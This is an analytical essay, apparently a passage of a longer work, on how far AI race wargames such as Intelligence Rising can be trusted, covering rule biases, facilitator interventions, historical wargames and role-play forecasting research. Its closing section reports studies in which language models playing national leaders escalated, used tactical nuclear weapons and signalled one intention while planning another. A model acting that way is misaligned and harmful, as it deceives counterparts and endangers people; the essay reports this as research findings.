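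In the game, the obstacles to taking over an AI company depend on which government is trying. When the American team tries, the facilitator typically asks for extra checks. One tests internal stability, to represent opposition in Congress. Another tests the government's soft power against the company's, to represent a challenge in court. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a much shorter example for China, in which the government nationalises the search company Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power.

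An extra check on one team can make a big difference, even if both teams play identically. If an attempt to nationalise a company must pass a test with a 60% chance of success, and the American team must also pass a second test with the same odds, China would succeed 60% of the time and the United States 36%. American players who learn about the second test may not attempt it at all.

The designers report that full nationalisation is acceptable in China but not in the West, and that this often helps China. They also think China generally does better at developing safe AI within its own borders, largely because its companies are easier to nationalise. These conclusions follow to some extent from the designers' own assumption about nationalisation.

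Not all of the gap comes from the rule, however. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often spent most of their turns planning together at one table, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American company teams acted without their government's knowledge much more often. This behaviour reflects the players' beliefs about China and the United States, and the players might have produced some of the gap without any extra checks.

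The assumption also has some basis. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and a president who tried to take over Alphabet would expect a similar fight. A rule that ignored this would make the game worse. But the size of the penalty can't be derived from precedent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention the Defense Production Act, a law they believe would let federal agencies take control of firms in the name of national security, and note that players very rarely use it. A designer who took that law more seriously might make the American check quite easy.

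Similarly, the American team faces elections and the Chinese team has no equivalent. Every two turns, or four game years, a die roll decides who governs the United States, with adjustments for unemployment, foreign interference and the state of the economy. The designers found that elections disrupted American strategy while China acted more consistently. These rules would tend to produce that contrast in any game, although the players chose how differently a new president would behave.

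### Asking in secret whether to cheat

In a few runs, the teams agreed to slow down AI development or to pursue it jointly. The facilitator could then use an optional rule called a defection check. She secretly asked each party whether it would keep the treaty or try to break it, and told them how easy it would be to break, which depended on how much effort they had put into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of researchers chose to cheat.

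Players had much more control over this result than over the safety roll, because each team could have answered that it would comply. The secrecy is also realistic, since a chief executive planning to break a treaty wouldn't tell the other signatories. A player who had to answer in front of everyone might comply out of embarrassment.

Still, the statement "Usually there is at least one defection" makes cheating sound more common than it may have been, because it can be true even when most parties keep their word. If each of four parties independently kept its word 80% of the time, all four would do so in about 41% of treaties (0.8⁴), and at least one would cheat in the other 59%. The designers do not report how many teams complied, which one would need to know to judge how likely a particular company is to cheat.

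The question may also prompt the cheating it is meant to measure. A real company that broke such a treaty would have to find the chips, hide the electricity bills and keep hundreds of engineers quiet, and somebody might object at each step. In the game, a player only has to answer yes or no in private, and the facilitator's question invites players to consider cheating even if they would never have thought of it. But without the question, some players who wanted to cheat and could not work out how to do so within the rules would look more honest than they were.

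### Why governments fall behind

Gruetzemacher and colleagues meant companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, and several rules work together to produce this.

Some discoveries bring in more researchers, which gives a team more dice and leads to more discoveries. A company that understands this will concentrate on acquiring talent, and players did focus heavily on it. The slides also require each team to assign all its researchers every turn, so players can put them on safety but cannot leave them idle. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* reports that in almost all of the early structured runs, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with every resource they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved dangerous. If the same requirement applied in those runs, players had less freedom to stop than that finding suggests.

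New capabilities also create "concerns", such as the effects of automated propaganda, which lower global stability until someone deals with them. In the designers' example, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Government teams therefore spend much of the game responding to harm that has already occurred, and the designers then describe governments as reactive.

The limit of two actions per turn, which the designers introduced to make attention scarce, applies to every team but restricts governments more than companies. A company's main work is research, which has its own step in each turn and doesn't use up an action. But a government has to fit passing laws, conducting diplomacy and running its armed forces into two actions every two years, so the United States can do only eight things over four turns. Real governments are slow, but they can negotiate with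 China, fund a safety institute and investigate a company in the same month, because different people do each job.

The players did have some freedom, and they often used it badly. Some government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules, though the game didn't require it, while the companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing transformative AI. The designers suggest that players struggled to think of inventive regulations, and real officials could plausibly have the same problem. The game arguably shows how officials can waste the little time they have, although the designers decided how much time the players got.

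### Rulings made in a hurry

A facilitator may have to rule on eight invented actions in a few minutes while four teams wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that adjudicating in real time "can be challenging" because the subject ranges from technical research to relations between great powers.

In one online run, a player made a move that the facilitator was not ready for. The teams had agreed to stop most work on more capable AI. China's cyber power was nearing a winning lead, so the American players agreed to ignore Alphabet's research on cyber weapons. Alphabet's player instead openly pursued the last step before AGI. The Americans had already used both their actions, so they could not respond that turn. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, which left the company with a single researcher. Alphabet rolled its one die for AGI, with a one-in-three chance of success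 under the rule on the slides, and failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons.

The most dramatic event in this run, in which Alphabet openly broke a treaty and started a war, owed a good deal to a confused player and a rushed ruling. Alphabet's player had wanted to keep the research secret but had not understood how secret moves worked. The facilitator wrote afterwards that such secrecy was reasonably plausible and that dice should have settled whether it held, but that the move had caught him off guard. If the research had stayed secret, China might never have attacked.

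Players of other games have noticed the same problem. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* proposes using a large role-playing game called The Endgame to test how AI might turn out, with game masters adjusting the starting conditions and the numbers. Someone who had played both The Endgame and an AI Futures game wished he could trust the simulation to respond accurately to creative strategies. He felt that both games were limited because the game master had to make ad hoc calls so quickly. He still thought he had learned about as much from The Endgame, which took ninety minutes, as from the AI Futures game, which took more than six hours.

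Players' complaints deserve some skepticism. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), a set of slides by a British Army wargaming instructor, includes the familiar protest "I lost; therefore, the game is bad!" But the facilitator of the Alphabet run was not a losing player, and he agreed that he should have handled the move differently.

Adding more rules would not solve this. Some players of the early structured version worked around its research system by inventing products and founding organisations that the designers had not thought of. A facilitator who could only apply written rules would have to forbid such ideas, and the game would lose some of its most useful results. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, reaches a similar conclusion about military games. He thinks that probably no game system can judge whether a player has correctly worked out what would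 defeat an opponent, so people will have to keep interpreting players' actions, with better tools to help them.

Simple rules can also be useful without being realistic in every detail. Mouat's slides quote the British engineer F. W. Lanchester, who often preferred a simple model that gives some insight to one so close to the real world that it leaves the world's mysteries unexplained. A safety roll is very crude, but it at least makes players face the fact that they might deploy a system without knowing whether it is safe. A more elaborate model of AI alignment would contain just as many guesses, in places where nobody would notice them.

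Sometimes a rule turns out more accurate than its designers expected. Gruetzemacher and colleagues deliberately made AI advance faster in their technology tree than in their own median forecasts. They wanted players to take rapid progress seriously, and a shorter timescale kept the politics familiar. By 2024, the "sped-up" rate had proved surprisingly accurate, "to our chagrin", as they put it. They could check the tree against real AI systems as those systems improved. The odds of the safety roll haven't been tested this way, because nobody has yet deployed the kind of system it represents.

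## When the control cell changes a game during play

An umpire who rules on a player's move is doing ordinary work, even if the ruling is poor. The people running the game intervene when they change what a player may do, undo something that has already happened, or add an event that no player caused. Some interventions destroy the evidence a game provides, but others leave most of it intact. Officials in Millennium Challenge 2002 made rulings and intervened in all three ways, and critics tend to call all of it rigging.

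### What each intervention leaves behind

A reset does the least harm, as long as the control cell keeps the first result on record. After the control cell restored Blue's ships in 2002, Cash could still ask why Blue's staff had not seen the attack coming. The next round is weaker evidence about surprise because both sides now know the tactic.

When control constrains one side during play, the result holds only under that constraint. Once control had forbidden Red to fire at the Marines' V-22s, the landing could show whether Blue's staff knew how to organise one, but not whether the aircraft would have survived the flight. A constraint can also harm parts of the game it doesn't cover. Rubel warns that Red's players may become cynical and stop taking the game seriously when control refuses them reasonable moves.

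Changing a ruling improves the evidence if it corrects a mistake, such as an umpire reading the wrong line of a table, but overturning a result merely because it is unwelcome hides what the game was run to find out. When the control cell overrules a computer model, as Van Riper says it repeatedly did in 2002, an analyst needs the original result, the replacement and the reason for the change to tell which happened.

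When the control cell takes over a player's decisions, the game stops being evidence about that player. The opponent still makes real choices, but against controllers who may want those choices to succeed. After the control cell had Red's batteries switch on their radars in 2002, Blue's staff still had to plan the strikes, and an analyst could study how well they planned them. But the strikes didn't test whether Blue could find a battery whose crew was trying to hide.

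When control scripts a result in advance, that result is not evidence about what would have caused it, but the players' response may still be worth studying. In 2002, for instance, control scripted the surrender on two islands but left Blue to plan its own attack on the other two.

### The Japanese game before Midway

The best-known intervention before 2002 took place in 1942. That spring, the Japanese navy planned to seize Midway, a small American atoll in the Pacific, and to destroy the US aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. From 1 to 4 May, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, the fleet's commander, gathered his officers on the battleship Yamato to wargame the operation. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, ran the game and served as chief umpire, so he was judging a plan that his own commander wanted.

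During one move, American planes from Midway bombed the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own aircraft were away attacking the island. An umpire, Lieutenant Commander Okumiya, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the Akagi and the Kaga. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which still sank the Kaga but left the Akagi only slightly damaged. The Kaga then returned to play for the next part of the game, the invasions of New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle, on 4 June, American aircraft wrecked all four carriers in the force, including the Akagi and the Kaga.

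This account comes from a book about the battle by Okumiya and Fuchida Mitsuo, the pilot who had led the attack on Pearl Harbor. In the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), the curator Rob Doane advises caution because no records of the game survive and Fuchida was the only eyewitness to describe it. Historians have also caught Fuchida in other errors, including a false claim that he attended the Japanese surrender on the USS Missouri. In *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a study for a US Army staff college, Hanson (2016) points out that Okumiya was there too, as an umpire. But the two men wrote their account together after Japan had lost the war, and it blamed someone else.

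Even if the story is true, Ugaki may have been right to change the result. Bombers flying level at high altitude seldom hit a moving ship, and in the real battle B-17s from Midway attacked the same carriers and missed with every bomb. Rubel thinks the umpires were right to stop a freak dice roll from deciding a game about what each side's forces could do.

This defence assumes that the planes in the game were level bombers. *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a naval wargaming blog, quotes the book's account at length, and the quoted passage mentions only land-based aircraft. The assumption is probably correct, because the Japanese expected to find one squadron of army bombers on Midway and no dive-bombers. The island actually had dive-bombers and torpedo planes as well, but none of its aircraft seriously damaged the Japanese carriers. Planes from the American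 carriers sank them. Ugaki's three hits were therefore closer to what happened than Okumiya's nine.

The Kaga's return needs a separate defence. A reader's comment under *More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* says that Alan Zimm offered one, reportedly arguing that there was no point in playing the Fiji operation without the carrier it needed. Kernan gave much the same reason for refloating Blue's fleet in 2002. This is fair if the staff only wanted to rehearse the next operation, but if they wanted to know whether the whole campaign could survive the loss of a carrier, they could have tested that by playing on without the Kaga. Japan later cancelled the invasions planned for that operation because it had lost the real ships.

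Hanson also repeats a more damaging story, in which the officer playing the Americans brought his carriers up early and struck the Japanese from the flank, much as the US Navy did in June. An umpire declared the move "impossible" and took the American carriers away, although the player pleaded with him in tears. The US Naval History and Heritage Command's overview of the battle, *H-006-1*, includes a version of this story without expressing any doubt about it.

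There are good reasons to doubt this story. The blog post traces it to a 1946 pamphlet by a former Japanese officer, Chihaya Masataka, who heard it second-hand and did not name his source. Fuchida and Okumiya leave it out, although it would have helped their case against Ugaki. If it did happen, it was worse than changing the bomb hits, because the umpire cancelled a player's decision and not just a lucky throw of the dice. Even so, the umpire may have honestly believed the move was impossible. The Americans reached their ambush in time because they were reading Japanese radio messages, which Yamamoto's staff did not suspect.

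Historians also disagree about whether the Japanese learned anything from the game. By Hanson's account, Yamamoto asked at the end of it what the Japanese carriers would do if American carriers caught them while their aircraft were attacking Midway. The air officer Genda Minoru answered with a motto that roughly means "We'll wipe them out." Rubel writes that the planners then ignored the question and did not even arrange wider searches. But Yamamoto ordered Vice Admiral Nagumo Chuichi, who commanded the carriers, to hold back half his bombers, armed with torpedoes, in case American ships appeared. Nagumo departed from this order during the battle, and some historians consider that the main cause of the defeat.

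The fleet played again on 25 May, the day before Nagumo sailed. This time the American carriers did come out. Japan sank both but lost one carrier, and two more were damaged. The blogger takes this as evidence against cheating, since such losses would have wrecked the timetable for the rest of the year and nobody seems to have overturned them. Few details survive, and Hanson suspects it was closer to a rehearsal than a game. Either way, the umpires let the unwelcome result stand and the plan stayed as it was, just as it had after Ugaki changed the earlier result.

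The popular lesson, that Japan lost because an admiral put his ships back on the table, is therefore weak. The hits he removed were unrealistic, and the question they raised came up anyway. The American wargaming historian Matthew Caffrey, whom the blog post quotes, describes that question as what would happen if the Americans hit first. A good staff could have rejected Okumiya's dice roll and still spent a day on that question.

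### Stop, or put the ships back?

Eight months earlier, in September 1941, the same navy had responded much better to a bad result when it gamed the attack on Pearl Harbor. Red's commander, Captain Ogawa Kanji, had served as naval attaché in Washington. His patrols found the Japanese early, and his forces broke up both waves and sank two carriers. Hanson writes that the staff then changed the route, so that the carriers would approach from the north and make a fast run south overnight, and played again. The second game went much better for Japan, though it still lost a carrier.

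That was effectively a reset, and it shows why organisers want them. If the staff had stopped after the first game, they would have known that the plan failed but not whether a different route would save it. Stopping might also mean that a lucky shot in the first hour sends home people who have travelled for a week of play, and that the organisers can't study what they had planned for the fourth day.

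Still, there are reasons to stop the game. Players whose losses have been reversed once may expect it again and take risks they would otherwise avoid. A second round also takes up time that the organisers could have spent finding out why the first went wrong. Rubel suggests a way round the expense in an essay printed in *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how military games fail. An institution can plan a series of games, so that one can end before meeting all its objectives and the next can continue from there.

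Continuing the game after an early ending is sensible for most organisers, but it is harmless only if the report includes the first result. Suppose an AI race game runs ten times. In four runs, an AI causes a catastrophe in the second round, and the facilitator rewinds so that everyone can play until the evening. One of those four runs still ends in catastrophe, as does one of the other six. A report that counted only final endings would show two catastrophes in ten runs, although five of the ten had at least one. That figure would mislead readers even if the facilitator had a good reason for every rewind.

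Hanson makes the same point about military games. He accepts that umpires may step in to correct a gross error or to serve another legitimate aim of the game, and he thinks they had to refloat the fleet in 2002. But he says they must write down what they changed and why, and he argues that failing to do so often causes more trouble than the intervention.

### The facilitator's hand in AI race games

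The facilitator of an AI race game can intervene by announcing news. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example from Intelligence Rising in which several companies rush to build the most advanced AI after a basic breakthrough becomes public. One of the teams may have made the breakthrough, or the facilitator may have introduced it as an "independent discovery".

A facilitator's announcement can help teams that are behind catch up. This is realistic enough, since rival laboratories often find the same thing at about the same time. But it can turn a race with one leader into a race with three, which worsens the odds at the final safety roll. The players still decide whether to rush, so they are partly responsible for the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say how often these announcements helped teams catch up.

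The Warsaw game for animal campaigners is easier to interpret, because its organisers disclosed that they had announced the AI breakthrough themselves before the slide towards war began.

A jump forward in time can also take decisions away from players, though less obviously. If a facilitator says, "Eighteen months pass, and the inspectors have found nothing," she has decided that nobody cheated carelessly enough to be caught, that no engineer talked to a journalist and that neither government lost patience. Players could have made any of these decisions. In the essay printed with Weuve and colleagues, Rubel writes that after such a jump the game becomes "a sort of story told by the umpires", and that reports rarely if ever mention this. The rules of Intelligence Rising include regular jumps, so every team at least knows they are coming. If a facilitator makes an unplanned jump because time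 in the room is running out, someone loses a turn.

The closing time can shape the ending in other ways. Races in Intelligence Rising often lead to last-minute negotiations, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues find that talks under this pressure usually fail to produce terms both governments can accept. When players do sign a hurried agreement, they often cheat, and a cyber or military conflict follows in the last minutes of the session. Real diplomats also run out of time, but in the game a facilitator decides when play ends, and giving the players another hour might lead to a different treaty.

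The facilitator may also play one of the actors, such as the AI when no participant is free to play it. The same person then decides what the AI attempts and whether it succeeds. Weuve and colleagues warn that controllers who play a side can forget that they work for the control cell and start playing to win.

In the Naval War College's Global game of 2000, a small group from control played the national leadership while Blue's commanders tried to act quickly at the brink of war. Rubel, who watched, writes that the game's directors pressed this group into fast, aggressive decisions, which let the commanders strike first and win overwhelmingly. The College then attributed the victory to the speed of its new computer networks. Rubel thinks the leadership was too unrealistic for the game to support any such conclusion. A facilitator who plays an AI in a hurry could similarly make a safety plan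 look better or worse than it is.

The published record of Intelligence Rising, an AI race game, contains few specific cases of facilitators changing a game during play. Its facilitators' form has questions about the main events and any changes to the format before or during play, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not list the answers, and most runs had no form. A facilitator also might not think of an independent discovery as a change of format. The three facilitators admitted that they pushed narratives in particular directions, but without identifying any run in which they did so.

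Steering by a lone facilitator is harder to detect than what control did in 2002. Control and Red's staff were different people then, so control had to write to Red's staff when it wanted a missile site to go quiet. Van Riper objected to the messages and copied them into his report. A lone facilitator sends no such messages, because she thinks of the breakthrough and announces it herself. She may also write the account of the game later. The players can't tell from her announcement whether the breakthrough came from a card, a die or her worry that the game was getting dull.

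The players also see only part of the game. If the facilitator rules on a secret theft, one team hears the result and the others have no reason to ask about it. Even the facilitators of Intelligence Rising found it hard to follow the whole game online, with many simultaneous video chats and private messages. A facilitator can also steer the game without meaning to. If she already believes that AI races end in disaster, a disaster will often seem to her the most plausible next event.

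To address undocumented shortcuts, Rubel recommends that the game director insist that umpires keep track of the main assumptions behind their rulings. In many AI race games, the facilitator is both the director and the only umpire, so unless someone else is taking notes, tracking those assumptions depends on her remembering to do it.

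## Whether players choose as real decision-makers do

Even a game without scripting or intervention can mislead, because its players may not choose as the people they represent would. The player who broke the invented treaty might be a graduate student who has never run an organization. Her choice was her own, but it may only show how a graduate student imagines a chief executive would act.

Experiments can partly show how much this matters. Researchers have asked people to act out real disputes and counted how often the players reached the same outcome as the real parties.

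### Acting out real disputes

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, compared three ways of predicting such decisions. He used six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise, four of them from earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. Everyone received the same description of a dispute and the same list of decisions that might have ended it.

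Some participants, mostly students, read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, used their training to do the same. Green wrote to 558 of these experts, and 21 sent back forecasts. Another 933 people, also mostly students, acted out the disputes, and each group's decision counted as its forecast.

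One dispute was a strike over nurses' pay. Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read their own roles before they read about the dispute, put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. If the two sides had not settled within half an hour, they had to accept the mediator. At the end, the players marked which decision on a list matched their own. In 18 of the 22 groups, they had reached the same decision as the real parties.

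Across the six disputes, the role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%. Random guessing would have scored 27%.

The game theorists did better than the role-players on only one dispute, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The consumers on the other side were not represented, so the players had no opponent to respond to. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued for leaving this case out. Without it, the game theorists scored 28%, about the same as guessing, and the role-players scored 61%.

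Green later added three disputes and combined the results in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Dispute | Guessing | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
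| An appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A takeover bid for a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers at a steel company, over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee and her employer, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria, over the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
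| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-players beat the game theorists on all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. The role-playing groups' most common outcome matched the real one in seven of the eight.

These players had no money at stake and usually no experience of the job they were pretending to do. Even so, the absence of the real decision-makers alone is not enough reason to dismiss a game.

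An outcome that occurs in a minority of games can also be worth attention. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. People using their own judgement put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12%, while 42% of the role-plays ended that way. Both methods suggested an agreement was more likely, but the contract was cancelled. Only the role-plays had given the two sides much reason to guard against that.

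### Objections to the experiments

Armstrong was not a neutral judge of this work, having run many of the earlier role-plays himself. He also writes that he expected reviewers to reject such an unwelcome result, so he told Green, with the journal editor's permission, that the paper would be accepted if Green gave reasonable answers to their concerns. The reviewers objected to the small samples and to differences in how much time participants had. Armstrong was not persuaded, and thought the design had, if anything, favoured the game theorists, who had volunteered and put their names to their forecasts. He did agree that someone who believed in game theory should repeat the study.

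Other critics suggested that Green had picked the kinds of disputes that game theorists predict poorly. Green responded by adding three cases that matched types of conflict on which game theorists had published predictions. The game theorists scored 39% on the new cases, up from 26% on the earlier ones, but the role-players scored 63%.

The economist Gary Bolton raised a different objection, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post on a commentary by George Wright. He argued that the designer of a role-play needs game theory to set it up. Even if that overstates the need for formal theory, somebody has to work out who the parties are and what they want before anyone can play them. Green interviewed the people involved in the pay-grade dispute, and the nurses' chief negotiator considered his description of the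 nurses' dispute fair and accurate. The designer of an AI race game has no comparable way to check a brief for the head of a company close to building superintelligence.

Green points out that eight disputes are a small sample and that he can't show they are typical. He also notes that in six of the eight cases, the list of possible decisions was drawn up after the dispute was over. His players had to end up at one of about three to six outcomes, and the right one was always on the list. This matters a great deal for AI race games, because nobody can be sure of listing the right outcome for a race that has not happened.

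A race also involves many decisions in a row. Suppose players match the real actors on 62% of decisions, which is Green's average, and a story depends on five decisions. If the errors are independent, the players will get the whole story right about 9% of the time (0.62⁵). Green's results therefore give some support to a game's answer to a narrow question, such as whether two companies would accept a particular deal, but very little to a story played out over four hours that ends in a war over Taiwan.

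### Experts, novices and interaction

Recruiting experts as players seems to do little on its own to make their choices more realistic. Green and Armstrong's *The Ombudsman* (2007) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight real conflicts. The experts were right 32% of the time and the novices 29%, according to *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, an announcement from the study's publisher, INFORMS.

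Imagining oneself in the other person's position did not help either. In *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), 27 postgraduates at a naval school and 103 second-year students thought through how each party to a conflict would see things, then predicted what would happen. The students were right 33% of the time and the naval postgraduates 31%, according to Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*. Having to respond to another person who wanted something else did help. When novices took the roles and dealt with one another on the same nine conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

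A facilitator who plays a rival company by working out alone what it would do is in much the same position as the people in the 2011 study, however much she knows about AI. This evidence suggests that giving a second company its own player would help more than using a better-informed facilitator.

Green's first study also has some evidence on casting. In eight of the groups that played the steel company, he gave the chairman's role to someone who called himself a natural leader and the financial roles to people good with numbers. Five of the eight reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups he cast at random. For the nurses' dispute, he also assembled two groups of people with relevant experience, including union negotiators and professional mediators. They talked for an hour and a half, longer than the students, and neither had settled when he stopped them. Both then said what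 decision they thought would have followed, and both were right. Two groups are too few to prove much, but experienced people may find more to argue about, and a thirty-minute game may force them into a deal or a breakdown they would otherwise have avoided.

People who know an industry can predict its behaviour better by role-playing it than by saying what they expect. In the late 1990s, executives at the New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy role-played rival generators in a new market. They ignored the result because it contradicted their beliefs about how the market would work. A manager told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one man's recollection, but it is a reason to record what players do separately from what they say they expect.

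Foreign policy experiments give mixed evidence on whether other people can stand in for real decision-makers. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World in Political Science, Military Affairs, and International Relations?*, gave military officers and students the same counterterrorism decision and found that they decided differently enough to make students a poor substitute. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, pooled 162 comparisons between political elites and ordinary people. He concluded that scholars exaggerate the gap, and that much of the difference in attitudes comes from factors such as age, sex and education. Most participants answered individually, so neither study settles how groups decide when they debate a crisis together.

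In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue that wargames are most useful to scholars for studying rare events on which little other evidence exists, because a game puts people in a situation closer to the real one than a survey does. They also warn that the result depends on whom the researcher recruits and what biases those people bring. An AI race fits their description of a rare event, but the realism that makes a wargame useful is hardest to check when the event has never happened.

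### The Sigma games

In 1964, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran two games, Sigma I in April and Sigma II in September, about what would happen if the United States stepped up the war in Vietnam. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) draws on the journalist David Halberstam's account of high-ranking officers acting out a bombing campaign against North Vietnam. The officers found that limited bombing would fail to achieve America's aims. Unlimited bombing had some military advantages, but on the whole they judged any bombing worse than none. President Johnson and his advisers chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed.

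The players on the North Vietnamese side were Americans with very different backgrounds from the leaders in Hanoi, but they still anticipated the most important fact about the campaign. One reason may be that this fact depended more on what bombs can do to a country's ability to fight, which officers understand professionally, than on the personalities of Ho Chi Minh and his colleagues.

The games did not predict the US government's own decision. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, took part in Sigma II. Five months later, in February 1965, he recommended sustained bombing of the North after an attack on an American base. Similarly, even if an organiser persuades a real chief executive to play herself, she may learn from the game that a course of action ends badly and still take it later, under pressure from investors and rivals after a bad week.

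Armstrong counts the episode as a success for role-playing, but he chose the example after the fact, and one correct forecast is much weaker evidence than Green's eight disputes.

### The people who played Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher, Avin and their co-authors describe who played in their 43 runs. Besides the training courses, think tanks and AI companies, there were runs for six student groups, three academic groups and two insurance companies. Another five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The conference runs had between 20 and 60 participants, while most others had eight to twelve.

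Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimate that in at least ten runs, more than half of the players worked in AI development or AI governance. In another 15, more than half were training to enter those fields, and in 14 more, at least a couple were working in or training for them. They argue that this makes the players' actions more realistic. Players with these backgrounds knew what a safety test or a chip shortage was, but that is different from having done the job, and knowing the subject helped Green and Armstrong's experts very little.

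The four runs for AI companies took place between May 2021 and May 2023, three of them before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The designers do not give those players' jobs or report their results separately. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published record whether people who work at AI companies race harder in the game than students do, which would be the most useful comparison.

Recruitment by word of mouth also kept the players socially similar. They were mostly young, well educated and well off, and lived in Europe or North America. Of the 43 runs, 21 took place in Britain and none in China. Many players were more comfortable in Western roles than as Chinese officials or executives, and the facilitators doubted that confident portrayals were accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties.

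In the game, players tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and AI companies as less responsible than either government. Few of the players can have had first-hand knowledge of Chinese decision-making, so their portrayal of China mainly reflects what Western students and AI specialists believe about it. Players also differed widely in how they portrayed a new Republican president. The designers take this as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do, but it could equally reflect the players' own political opinions.

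The players' concern about AI risk also makes it harder to interpret their failure to delay a transformative system over safety, because at least one team championed AI safety in almost every run. The result could mean that less worried executives would certainly go ahead, since even worried people did. But players who think AI companies are reckless may also have played them recklessly, however careful they would be themselves. In that case, more worried players would make the companies look more dangerous. A facilitator could begin to separate these explanations by asking each player afterwards whether she did what she would have done herself or what she thought Alphabet would do.

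### What players do not have to lose

Real executives face pressures that a role brief can describe but not reproduce. The chief executive of an AI company may own shares whose value depends on staying ahead. Her board can dismiss her, and her investors can refuse the next round of funding. Her lawyers may tell her that a plan is illegal, and she could be personally liable if she proceeds. The engineers she needs can resign and join a rival, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023 after its board dismissed Sam Altman.

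A player has less reason to race than a real executive because she holds no shares, but she also has less to stop her because she has no lawyers or board. It is hard to say whether these differences make her more or less likely to race overall. They could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to.

The difference between players and real decision-makers is clearest for extreme acts. Players used nuclear weapons in a few runs of Intelligence Rising, while no government has used one in war since 1945. A player who orders a strike knows that it will kill no one, and she may be curious to see how the facilitator responds.

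Players have different things at stake from real decision-makers, mainly the opinion of the people in the room. In discussing whether his own field's experiments were biased, Armstrong cites research suggesting that participants care more about looking good than about pleasing the experimenter. At a conference on AI risk, a player might look good by arguing for caution or by giving an entertaining performance as a ruthless billionaire.

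Green's role-players also lacked real stakes and still did well, so stakes can't be essential. But most of them were acting out things they could easily imagine from working life, such as asking for more money or defending a budget. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to release a system that might be more capable than all of humanity, so players in AI race wargames have no similar experience to draw on.

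A company usually takes months over a decision like this, and people who were not in the first meeting have a chance to object. In a game, two or three people settle it in a few minutes. Longer deliberation can make a choice more careful, but it can also give a determined faction time to win. The half-hour turns in Intelligence Rising leave little time for either.

### Language models as players

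Some researchers now replace the human players with language models, which are cheap, always available and able to play the same game hundreds of times. This raises two questions, whether the model behaves like a person and whether it behaves like the particular person or government it represents.

Early experiments found large differences between models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight fictional countries interact over two simulated weeks, with the same model playing all eight. They tested five models, all long since superseded. All five escalated to some degree, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm was far more violent than the rest. Because the scenario and roles stayed the same, changing the model was enough to change how dangerous the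 simulated world looked.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had GPT models of the time respond in place of the human teams. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models differed from the experts on particular actions and could be more aggressive. The results changed with the model, the strategic instructions, and whether the model decided directly or first wrote out a discussion among the players. In those discussions, the imaginary players agreed with each other far too readily.

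In the same experiment, telling the model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. If descriptions that strong had no significant effect, a designer can't assume that a role brief such as "a cautious chief executive with impatient investors" will have one. The models tested are old, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better, but a designer should test this before relying on it.

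*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used much more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of them, and no model chose to give in. The models reasoned about each other's intentions and sometimes signalled one thing while planning another. They also had distinct styles, and the rules affected them differently. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it knew that a game would end on a certain turn, a detail many designers would treat as a matter of scheduling.

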